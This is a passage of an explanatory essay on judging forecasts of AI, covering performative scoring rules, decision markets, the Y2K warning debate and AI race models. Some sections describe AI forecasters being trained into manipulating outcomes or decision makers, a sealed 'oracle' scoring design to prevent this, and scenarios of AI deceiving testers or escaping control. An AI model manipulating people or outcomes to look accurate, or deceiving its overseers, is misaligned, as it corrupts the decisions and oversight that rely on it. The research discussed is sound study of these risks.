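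For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a rule can make the gap as small as anyone likes if the stakes rise exponentially with the probability. But to keep the gap to one point when *a* is 0.3, such a rule has to penalize a small misreport near 80% about 8,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%. If the misreport near 50% cost 10 cents, the one near 80% would cost about $800. A forecaster would then have little reason to work on questions with roughly even odds, and many AI questions are of this kind. The researchers also prove that every rule with such a small gap has stakes that vary exponentially, so a different formula wouldn't avoid the problem.

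When a question has three or more outcomes, even exponential stakes can't guarantee that an honest forecast scores best. Under any proper scoring rule, some reactions to the forecast will make the best-scoring report wrong by an amount roughly proportional to the forecast's influence. This matters for AI timelines because a forecast of when AGI will arrive usually covers several periods, such as before 2030, 2030 to 2035, and later. Asking "by 2030?" and "by 2035?" separately and adding up the scores doesn't help, because the total is itself a proper score for the whole question.

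The researchers also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions. Across 948 runs, the best report missed the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, about the same as wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the error was above 0.138. But the trend line through the results implies that the simulated forecasters had an average influence of roughly 0.56, far more than any AI forecaster is likely to have.

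### Fining forecasters who exaggerate

Since the score itself can't do the whole job, a tournament could check forecasters for dishonesty and fine those it catches. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds such audits to the straight-line model. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect, so suppose the expected fine is (*k*/2) × *d*², where *k* measures how severe the audits are. The best report becomes

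*p* = *c* + *a*(2*c* − 1) / (2(1 − 2*a*) + *k*).

To cut the exaggeration in the example from 15 points to one, *k* has to be 11.2. The expected fine for exaggerating by 15 points would then be 0.126, more than half of an honest forecaster's expected Brier score. No fine eliminates the incentive to exaggerate, because the expected fine for a very small exaggeration is almost zero.

Chan finds that a fixed fee works better than a score when the forecast changes the outcome. A forecaster who receives the same payment whatever happens, minus any fine, gains nothing by making the event more predictable, and honesty is the best strategy. The drawback is that the forecaster also gains nothing by doing more research.

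Audits also require somebody who knows what the honest forecast would have been. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one, and this is especially likely for AGI, because well-informed people disagree by decades about when it will arrive. An auditor could more easily check whether forecasters believe what they publish, by comparing the published date with their spreadsheets, private messages and bets. That would catch someone who published 2028 while privately expecting 2035, but not someone who had talked themselves into believing 2028.

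A grader also can't correct for exaggeration without knowing how readers react. In another of Chan's models, extreme forecasts push the true probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win don't bother to vote. The best-scoring report for a likely event is then lower than its true probability. A confident AGI forecast might likewise provoke a clampdown that makes AGI less certain.

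### When the forecast guides a decision

Governments and funders often want forecasts to help them choose between policies. As the Covid example showed, a conditional forecast can remain correct whichever policy they choose. But the forecaster may still gain by steering them towards the policy whose results are easiest to predict.

Suppose a foundation will fund whichever of two teams seems more likely to solve an AI safety problem. If funded, Team A has a 50% chance of success and Team B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the foundation funds Team A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead gives Team A only 20%, the foundation funds Team B, and the honest forecast of 25% for Team B has an expected score of 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because Team A is never funded.

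The numbers come from a 2010 paper by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. They proved that if a decision maker always picks the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a single forecaster will lead the decision maker to the right one. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, instead of giving higher scores when things turn out well.

Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result, which covers decision makers who may react to forecasts in many different ways. Suppose officials choose the less predictable of two policies whenever the forecasts are roughly honest. The forecaster then gains by distorting the forecasts enough that officials choose the more predictable policy instead. In some cases the forecaster's best strategy includes a wrong forecast even for the policy that officials adopt. A scoring rule that didn't depend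 on how officials react to forecasts would have to prevent such distortion for every possible reaction, and no ordinary rule can do that.

One solution is for the decision maker to choose partly at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, study decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of each option before someone chooses between them. If every option has some chance of being chosen, the organiser can divide each score by that chance. Suppose the foundation funds the team that looks better with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. If it happens to fund the less promising team, it multiplies the forecaster's score by 20. The expected total is then

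0.95 × (score for one team ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (score for the other ÷ 0.05),

which is just the sum of the two scores. Steering the foundation no longer changes anything, and giving Team A 20% instead of 50% worsens the expected total by 0.3² = 0.09. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) offer a version in which people buy and sell securities instead of submitting probabilities to a scoring rule.

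A foundation might accept a 5% chance of funding the weaker team, but a government could hardly use a lottery to decide whether to abandon AI safety rules or let a rival buy advanced chips. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Making the bad option very unlikely doesn't help much, because the organiser then has to multiply a rarely given score by an enormous number.

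### Giving the forecaster a share in the result

A decision maker who doesn't want to randomise can instead reward the forecaster when the decision turns out well. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) compares this to giving the forecaster shares in the decision maker's project. Each share might pay a dollar for every unit of benefit, so the forecaster wants to recommend the best option. The decision maker can also sell the forecaster more shares at gradually rising prices. The forecaster buys until the next share costs more than they expect it to pay, which reveals how much benefit they expect.

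This method reveals the expected benefit of the recommended option but can't reward the expert for getting the probabilities right. Suppose the best policy has ten equally likely results, some excellent, while another policy is certain to end badly. An expert paid for accuracy would recommend the certain failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a rule never gives the expert a reason to recommend the wrong option, it can't strictly reward honesty about anything except the expected benefit of the recommended option. For example, it can't strictly reward an honest probability that AGI arrives by a certain year.

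Boeken and colleagues identify an exception. If the best option beats every alternative by at least some known margin, the decision maker can add an accuracy bonus smaller than that margin without tempting the forecaster to recommend the wrong option. For example, if benefits run from 0 to 1 and the best policy always beats the next by more than 0.05, the bonus can be as large as 0.05. But the decision maker has to know the margin in advance, and on AI policy people disagree even about which option is best.

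It would also be hard to set the payout for one share in "AI going well". A company could base it on profits, but then forecasters would gain from advice that helped the company and harmed everybody else. A government would have to put a value on safety, economic growth, military power and perhaps human survival, and then measure them years later. After a bad enough outcome, nobody would be left to pay the forecasters. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that with several experts, none should be able to profit from a fall in the project's value, since that could reward them for advice that makes the project fail.

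### Making forecasters compete

Hudson avoids the need to agree on what is good by using at least two forecasters and scoring them against each other. Each forecaster's result is their own score minus the average score of the others. If one forecaster makes the world more predictable, everyone's score improves equally, so nobody gains an advantage.

This can be checked in the AGI example. Suppose investors react to the average of two forecasts, one of 85% and one of 70%. The average is 77.5%, so the true probability becomes 72.25%. Both forecasters' Brier scores contain the same unpredictability, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the difference between their squared errors, 0.0163 for the exaggerator and 0.0005 for the honest forecaster, so the exaggerator loses by about 0.016. More generally, if one exaggerates by *d* and the other by *e*, the first forecaster's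 advantage is

(1 − *a*)(*e*² − *d*²).

As long as *a* is below 1, the first forecaster does best by setting *d* to zero, whatever the second one does.

Hudson proves a similar result for forecasts that guide a decision. With two or more forecasters and a suitable way of combining their answers, the decision maker can reliably identify the best option, which Othman and Sandholm had shown to be impossible with one forecaster. The only symmetric scoring rules that make this possible are zero-sum, meaning that one forecaster's gain is always another's loss.

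Hudson trained small AI models to forecast the results of eight possible actions. Models trained to maximise their own accuracy became very good at predicting the action the decision maker took, because they influenced the choice, but their forecasts became worse across all eight actions. Models trained to compete kept improving across all eight, and the decision maker got better results from using them. Models that had already learned to manipulate the choice did so much less after they were trained to compete.

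The proof's main weakness is its assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real AI forecasters disagree and have different information. A forecaster with inside knowledge of chip supplies might still gain by steering readers towards a future in which chips mattered most, because it could beat its rivals there. Hudson's experiment tested this only mildly, by making two versions of the same model give slightly different answers.

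### Scoring inaccuracy without unpredictability

The Brier score leads influential forecasters astray because it includes unpredictability. A grader who could subtract that part would be left with (*p* − *f*)², which is zero for any fixed point and positive for everything else. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate it without knowing the true probability. If a forecaster gives the same probability *p* to *n* similar events, and a share *s* of them happen, the estimate is

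(*s* − *p*)² − *s*(1 − *s*) / (*n* − 1).

The subtraction corrects for luck. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events and 80 of them happen. The squared gap between 70% and 80% is 0.01 and the correction is about 0.0016, so the estimated inaccuracy is 0.0084. If there are only ten events and eight happen, the correction rises to 0.0178 and the estimate falls slightly below zero. Ten events are too few to show that the forecaster was wrong. A single estimate may be far off, but the estimates are right on average, so the forecaster still does best by reporting honestly.

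With one event, *n* − 1 is zero and the formula doesn't work. The first arrival of AGI is a single event, so this method can't score a forecast of its date. It might work for smaller questions, such as how many of 50 new models will pass a certain test, but only if the results are reasonably independent. If all 50 models succeed or fail together because they rely on the same breakthrough, *s* is either 0 or 1. The correction is then zero, which leaves the ordinary Brier score and its incentive to exaggerate.

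### Sealed forecasts

A forecast that nobody reads can't change the outcome. In 2017 the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke applied this idea to an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. Most of the time, people read the oracle's answer and don't score it. In a few randomly chosen cases, a machine hides the answer from everyone until the event is over, and the oracle is scored only in those cases. Because the oracle can't affect the outcomes on which it is scored, it can't raise its score by manipulating people.

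A tournament could do the same with human forecasters. It might collect 200 forecasts, choose 20 by lottery to keep sealed, and score only those. Forecasters wouldn't know in advance which ones would stay sealed, so they would have to treat every question as if it might be scored.

However, a sealed forecast predicts what will happen if nobody reads it, so it may be wrong when people do. Suppose AGI by 2035 has a 60% chance if the forecast stays secret, and the forecaster honestly writes 60%. If the tournament publishes the forecast and investors react as in the earlier example, the true probability becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.7) = 67%. Readers would need to know the response function to make that adjustment themselves.

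Sealing also works badly for long-range AI timelines. The organisers would have to keep the forecast secret until 2035, and the forecaster would have to avoid giving the same opinion in interviews, essays or conversations with investors. Sealing is much more practical for questions that resolve within months.

### Many small forecasters

Using many forecasters can reduce each one's reason to exaggerate without keeping anything secret. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simple prediction market that publishes an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by how much money each trader has. A trader with 1% of the money has only 1% of the market's influence. If the market's *a* is 0.3, that trader's best report near 70% differs from the true probability by only about 0.06 percentage points.

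The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents. If it had published their average, each respondent would have had even less influence than that trader. A famous essayist who publishes alone controls the whole forecast and therefore all of its influence. This gives surveys and markets an advantage here, even if their members know no more about AI.

However, relying on small traders removes only the incentive to manipulate. The market price can still affect investment, and if there are several fixed points, the market may settle at a harmful one. A rich trader can also distort the price. In the model, the small traders' forecasts are then more accurate than the market's, though readers would usually see only the price. The analysis leaves out repeated trading and private information, which both matter in real markets.

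### When the forecaster is an AI

Designers have more control over an AI forecaster than tournament organisers have over people. Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish two ways of training one. The first selects whichever forecasts score best, including through their effects on the world, and so rewards manipulation. The second takes each outcome as given and adjusts the forecast only to match it better, which leads towards fixed points under suitable conditions. This is like the newspaper repeatedly correcting its bank-run forecast. Which fixed point the training reaches depends largely on where it starts.

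Even careful designers could reintroduce the problem by accident. If they train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best total score, they may select one whose forecasts make the outcome easier to predict. Hudson warns that commercial competition could have the same effect. A model trained only on historical data, where its forecasts could change nothing, might also start to steer outcomes once people read its forecasts.

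### What a tournament could adopt now

Ordinary proper scores are good enough for most participants in an AI forecasting tournament. The organisers could estimate how much the true probability would plausibly change if one person's published forecast rose by 10 points. If it would change by less than a fifth of a point, the Brier score gives that person almost no reason to lie, and the organisers should worry more about badly worded questions.

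Some precautions are easy to take where influence might be larger. Organisers can collect forecasts privately, publish only the average, and limit each person's weight in it. They can use the logarithmic score, which leaves less room for exaggeration than the Brier score, though they would need to explain its severe penalties to newcomers. They can also pay people by how far they beat the average of the other entrants, an idea based on Hudson's method. A single prize for the top scorer would be a poor substitute, because someone in the middle of the field loses nothing by gambling on an extreme forecast.

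Most of the score could come from questions about the next six months, with a random selection sealed until they resolve. Long-range AGI forecasts are still worth collecting, but organisers should publish them with the forecaster's reasoning and financial interests, because a score can't ensure that they're honest.

All these rules assume that forecasters want a good score more than anything else. Boutilier (2011) notes in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* that scoring rules usually rest on this assumption, although experts often care about the decisions their forecasts will influence. Boutilier concludes that such an expert usually has an incentive to misreport.

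A forecaster can gain more from moving share prices than they lose by misreporting their beliefs to a tournament. Suppose a tournament pays $1,000 × (1 − Brier score), and a forecaster with no influence over AGI believes its probability is 70%. Publishing 85% lowers their expected payout by 0.15² × $1,000 = $22.50. But if they own $100,000 of AI shares and the higher forecast raises the price by 0.1%, they gain $100. The tournament would have to pay more than four times as much to make honesty worthwhile, and more than 400 times as much for someone with $10 million of shares.

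Reputation can matter more than money, and it doesn't always favour honesty. A forecaster who hopes to advise governments for decades has good reason to protect a record of accuracy, but someone who needs attention this year may gain more by predicting a startling date, because readers will see the prediction long before anyone can grade it. The essayists and company heads whose forecasts move the most money don't need to enter a forecasting tournament.

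## How should a warning be judged when people act on it?

Most people who warn of a disaster would rather prevent it than earn a good score for predicting it. If their warning succeeds, no disaster happens, so a grader who looks only at the outcome can't tell the warning from a false alarm.

In the Covid example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing, which prevents the outbreak, only if the forecast is above 50%. Every forecast is therefore wrong, but some get better Brier scores than others (lower is better). A forecaster who publishes 80% prevents the outbreak and scores 0.64. One who publishes 30% lets it happen and scores 0.49. The best possible score, 0.25, goes to a forecaster who publishes exactly 50%, which is just too low to make officials act, so the outbreak happens. Publishing 51% would prevent it and worsen the score by only 0.01.

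A forecast that a virus will cause many cases without distancing and few with it is still right when officials choose distancing and few cases follow. But a sceptic who thought the virus harmless and predicted few cases either way would also have been right about the number of cases. The two forecasts differ only on what would have happened without distancing, so a grader needs other evidence to judge between them.

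### How much a quiet outcome proves

Suppose a grader starts out thinking that a warning is as likely to be right as to be a false alarm. If it is right, preparations prevent trouble 90% of the time. If it is a false alarm, there is never any trouble. After a quiet outcome, the chance that the warning was right is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%,

hardly different from 50%. A quiet outcome in a place that ignored the warning can be much more informative, as these invented figures show.

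| Where nothing went wrong | Chance of this if the warning was right | Chance the warning was right |
|---|---|---|
| A place that prepared | 90% | 47% |
| A place that did nothing and got no help | 20% | 17% |
| A place that did nothing but gained from others' repairs | 70% | 41% |

The argument about the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is largely about which of the last two rows applies.

### The year 2000 problem

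Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, which meant that many computers would read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, people feared that computers everywhere would fail at midnight on 1 January 2000, causing power cuts and wiping out bank records. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts US spending on preparations at about $100 billion. Estimates of worldwide spending range from $300 billion to $500 billion, but Thomas warns in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that there is little good evidence for them.

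Hundreds of things then went wrong, nearly all minor. Eight hundred slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a Pentagon system for processing satellite intelligence failed for a few hours. In the worst British case, discovered later, a computer system used in nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

The official record is incomplete. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries had reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there. Deseret News reported that the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said many people abroad were simply embarrassed. But a fault that a company can fix before anyone notices is less serious than the catastrophe people feared.

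In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on the Y2K bug was wasted. He points to Italy, whose official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. Its head thought only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year. Some Italian courthouse computers failed, but the country carried on as usual, and so did small businesses elsewhere that had done nothing to prepare.

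Quiggin also thinks people could have known this in advance. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultants Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was zero. He would have repaired the few systems that had to run without interruption and fixed the others only if they failed.

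### Were the unprepared countries just lucky?

Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K work for several years, replies that the countries that started late gained from everyone else's efforts. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code. By the end they cost a few cents per line, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported, because programmers had developed tools that automated most of the work. The early starters had also found out which kinds of equipment had the fault and pressed suppliers to correct it.

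Italy had also done more than its reputation suggested. It spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, roughly half the $195 spent in the United States. Other countries did far less. On a similar measure, Bulgaria spent $2 while Sweden spent $318, yet the only Bulgarian problem on the Senate committee's list is that some internet servers were unavailable shortly after midnight. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that poorer countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. That may explain Bulgaria's outcome, but it doesn't explain Italy's well.

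Quiggin answers the argument about shared repairs. If engineers really had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, other countries' work couldn't have helped Italy much. And if waiting was cheaper, Australia should have waited too.

The second point holds for one country but not for all of them together. Suppose a fault in one company's software would cost each of ten countries $1 billion. One country spends $500 million finding it, and the company sends the correction to all ten. This prevents $10 billion in losses, but the $500 million looks wasted because nothing goes wrong. The other nine countries were right to wait only because one country paid to find the fault.

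The most useful evidence comes from tests. In late 1998 experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other machines, to fail. By the end of 1999, test results pointed to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower, according to the Senate committee. Repairs can hardly explain that gap, because the figure came from testing chips, not from counting failures in January 2000. Embedded chips were behind the most frightening predictions because nobody could have replaced them all in time. In business software, however, programmers found and corrected thousands of date errors, many of which would have stopped companies from billing customers or paying staff.

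So the warning was right about business software and badly wrong about embedded chips. Much of the spending was probably unnecessary, as Thomas partly concedes. He says some suppliers, hoping to sell upgrades, refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

### Checks that don't depend on the outcome

One way to judge a warning is to check whether the mechanism behind it exists. For Y2K, engineers could test this by setting a clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear utility did so in 1998, its computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did it at a car plant, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. But such faults were uncommon. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates in some way, of which about three had faults.

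*AI 2027* says that AI will speed up AI research, and there is some evidence that this has begun. Lifland and colleagues report that Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding four times as fast, compared with 1.25 times as fast seven months earlier. METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part in its study. Kokotajlo's own estimate was a twofold speed-up. However, the bad ending of *AI 2027* also requires AI to escape its developers' control, and faster coding is not evidence that this will happen.

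Near misses can help with this second part. On the last day of 1996, software at an aluminium plant failed because it couldn't handle the 366th day of a leap year, and the shutdown damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software but heard about the failure in time to switch to manual control. This is almost a controlled experiment on a date warning, because only one of the two plants was warned, although the fault was not the Y2K fault itself.

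For AI, a near miss would be a model doing on a small scale what the warning said it would do on a large one. Investigators would have to establish why it happened. If a model deletes a company's files because it misread an instruction, we learn little about whether AI will resist being switched off. If developers keep fixing such problems cheaply after they appear, that supports Quiggin's approach more than a forecast of catastrophe.

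Comparing places that heeded a warning with places that ignored it works badly for the worst AI risks. If one company lost control of a very powerful AI, countries that had banned such systems could suffer as much as the rest. Graders could still compare the number of accidents at developers that do and don't take some precaution. But a careless developer may look safe because it uses safety methods that a careful one published.

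It also matters whether the forecaster said in advance what would prevent the harm. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a "slowdown" ending as well as a "race" ending, which gives graders something to look for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more specific in their 2025 book. They say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, and they want an international treaty to stop anyone from building it. If somebody builds it this way and humanity survives, they will have been wrong, and they won't be able to say it was because people heeded the warning. But their warning has no date, and Yudkowsky now refuses to give one, so the passing of time alone can't prove it wrong.

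### Have warnings slowed AI down?

No forecast of dangerous AI has demonstrably slowed AI development so far. By August 2026, AI had fallen somewhat behind the pace of *AI 2027*, probably because the scenario was too fast rather than because its readers slowed development. Cloud companies were roughly doubling their spending that year, and progress had sped up by autumn.

Progress might have been even faster without the warnings if they kept some talented people out of AI, but nobody has measured this. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprinted 2025 *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, concludes that nothing the followers of his ideas did slowed AI down. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, the people warning about AI were on the defensive, while companies kept building data centres.

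Forecasts have had more success in redirecting AI, as with the American limits on chip sales to China. But officials imposed those limits mainly because they feared losing a race, so they were responding more to forecasts of powerful AI than to warnings that AI itself was dangerous.

Graders should distinguish what developers do because of a forecast from what they do after a failed test or an accident. Suppose a company holds back a model because it deceived the people testing it. If the company would have released the model had it passed, the test caused the delay. If it would have waited anyway because it expected models of that size to be dangerous, the forecast caused the delay. The forecast can still deserve some credit in the first case, since it may be why anyone ran the test. The Swedish utility that set its clocks forward to test for the year 2000 problem probably wouldn't have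 done so without a warning.

A legislature that passes a law a month after an accident is probably responding to the accident, even if its members quote old forecasts in the debate.

### Warnings that attracted builders

There is better evidence that warnings sped AI up. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Ben Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited Webmind, the New York company Goertzel founded, in 2000 to persuade the company to "maybe stop" trying to build AGI. Yudkowsky didn't succeed, and Goertzel is still trying to build it. In 2010, according to the *New York Times* profile, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. An introduction followed by an investment is stronger evidence than somebody's memory of an inspiring book, although DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere.

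The best-known case is OpenAI, which Altman has partly credited to Yudkowsky. In April 2026 Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, told a jury that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). He testified that he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. By his account, Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk said this was why OpenAI existed, and that he had wanted "an open-source non-profit", the opposite of Google (Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

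Musk had an obvious interest in telling the story this way. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reports that lawyers disputed how much AI safety mattered to him. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging him about AI safety. The jury's verdict for Altman doesn't settle what Musk was thinking in 2015. Altman's email to Musk that May is better evidence that worry about Google played a part, because it was written long before the lawsuit.

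In a remark collected by Quotewise, Yudkowsky accepts that OpenAI came out of a conference about the risk of an AI disaster, and calls it "basically the worst possible way of doing anything".

Y2K warnings worked better than warnings about AGI because companies usually benefited from following them. A company that fixed how its software handled dates protected itself whatever other companies did, and its auditors and lawyers were pressing it to act. An AI company that stops development alone loses customers and staff while its rivals continue. Someone who believes that AGI is near and dangerous can easily decide to build it first, and more carefully. Such people accept the forecast but reject the advice to stop, so it makes sense to judge the effects of the two separately. Otherwise, a warning could get a better score for predicting a danger that it helped bring closer.

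### "It would have happened if you hadn't listened"

Any forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say that the warning prevented it. Quiggin thinks this excuse distorted decisions about Y2K long before 2000 arrived. Managers who paid for repairs took little risk, because a quiet new year would always look like proof that the repairs had worked. Managers who advised waiting could expect blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything broke. Sceptics can just as conveniently say that nothing would have happened anyway. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that when the day passed quietly, "everyone claimed victory".

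When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster may say that the warning prevented it. Graders should consider this excuse only if people did what the forecaster had said would prevent the harm, and did it in time and on a large enough scale to work. Someone who said that only a worldwide ban could avert a catastrophe by 2030 can't later say that a law requiring companies to publish safety reports prevented it. Even when the excuse meets these conditions, graders should base any credit on evidence such as tests and near misses, not on the absence of a disaster.

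Forecasters can make a warning easier to judge by publishing three probabilities, for example a 60% chance of harm if people ignore the warning, a 5% chance of harm if they heed it, and a 30% chance that they will heed it. Each can be given a Brier score, where lower is better. If people ignore the warning and no harm follows, the 60% forecast scores 0.36, and the forecaster can't claim that the warning prevented the harm. If people heed it and no harm follows, the 5% forecast scores 0.0025 and the 30% forecast scores 0.49, but the 60% forecast can't be scored because people didn't ignore the warning.

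By this standard, people who have warned of dangerous AI by a certain date can't yet use the excuse. No government has signed a treaty to stop superintelligence, and companies are still trying to build it. If someone forecast a catastrophe by 2030, and 2030 passes without one while development continues at full speed, the forecast will have been wrong.

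## How should policy based on AI timelines be judged?

A government that prepares for AGI by 2030 may have decided well even if AGI doesn't arrive by then, just as people whose houses never burn down weren't wrong to buy fire insurance. Officials have to choose before they know the outcome, so it is fairer to judge them on what they knew or could easily have found out, how bad each possible mistake would have been, and whether the policy itself changed when AGI was likely to arrive.

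### When two forecasts recommend the same policy

Suppose AGI by 2030 would cost a country 140 if its government had done nothing, through accidents, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Preparing costs 10 and reduces the damage to 40. Being unprepared therefore costs an extra 100 if AGI arrives, and if the probability of that is *q*, preparing pays when

100*q* > 10, or *q* > 10%.

| Probability of AGI by 2030 | Expected cost if the government prepares | Expected cost if it does nothing |
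|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 7 |
| 10% | 14 | 14 |
| 20% | 18 | 28 |
| 60% | 34 | 84 |

One adviser puts the probability at 20% and another at 60%. Both figures are above 10%, so the government should prepare whichever adviser is right. If the true figure is 20%, there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive. The opposition would then accuse the government of wasting 10, and a neighbouring country that did nothing would look wiser even though it had made the worse bet.

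Now suppose the government publicises the 60% figure to win support for its plan. Investors notice, AI companies raise more money, and the true probability rises by five percentage points. Since AGI causes a loss of 40 even when the country is prepared, the publicity adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 40 = 2. The publicity doesn't change the government's decision, because it was going to prepare anyway.

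Publicity is worth much more when officials would otherwise make the wrong choice. If they believed 5%, they would do nothing, and if the true probability was 60%, their expected cost would be 84. Publicising the 60% figure would raise the true probability to 65% but would also persuade them to prepare, which would cut the expected cost to 36. (A government that expected AGI to do more good than harm would count the extra five points as a benefit.)

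### How beliefs about rivals affect safety

Publicity might also change how carefully AI companies work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

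A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more winning the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, at

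*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Two bitter rivals with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1 would each choose a safety level of 0.5, so there would be a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams it would be 80%.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader needs to worry only about the runner-up. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, because the runner-up would then have to take too much risk to overtake it. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival chooses a safety level of only 0.3. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the researchers' formulas.

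| Hostility (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Sharing everything can be safer than each team knowing only about itself, but only when hostility is fairly low and cutting corners makes a big difference.

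In this model, safety depends on how close the teams are to each other, not on when AGI will arrive. A published timeline could still affect safety indirectly by attracting more teams, or by increasing hostility if it comes with talk of a national struggle. Teams that expect the race to end next year might also decide that skipping a month of tests could win it, which would have the same effect as a smaller *μ*.

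False beliefs about a rival could be especially harmful. Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse them, but a leader might apply their rule to the lead it believes it has. In that case, if a leader is 0.6 ahead of a bitter rival but officials convince it that the lead is only 0.1, it would cut its safety level from 0.6 to 0.1, raising the chance of disaster from 40% to 90%.

The percentages shouldn't be taken literally. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others do, that only the winner's AI matters, and that precautions always slow a team down. But customers may avoid an unreliable product, and governments can require tests. The researchers also thought in 2013 that AI teams were close to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was. Companies now publish benchmark scores with every new model, so they know far more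 about each other. Secrecy isn't an easy remedy, because it makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

### A Manhattan Project without a date

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, put AGI first among its recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress* called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The report recommended that Congress fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Pentagon give AI equipment its highest priority rating, "DX", so that suppliers had to fill those orders before others.

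The recommendation gives no date or probability for AGI, with or without the programme. The accompanying chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. One commissioner nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found no evidence for this in the 793-page report, which mentions AGI only where it recommends the race. The article compares the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. This matches the case in the race model where the leader underestimates its lead.

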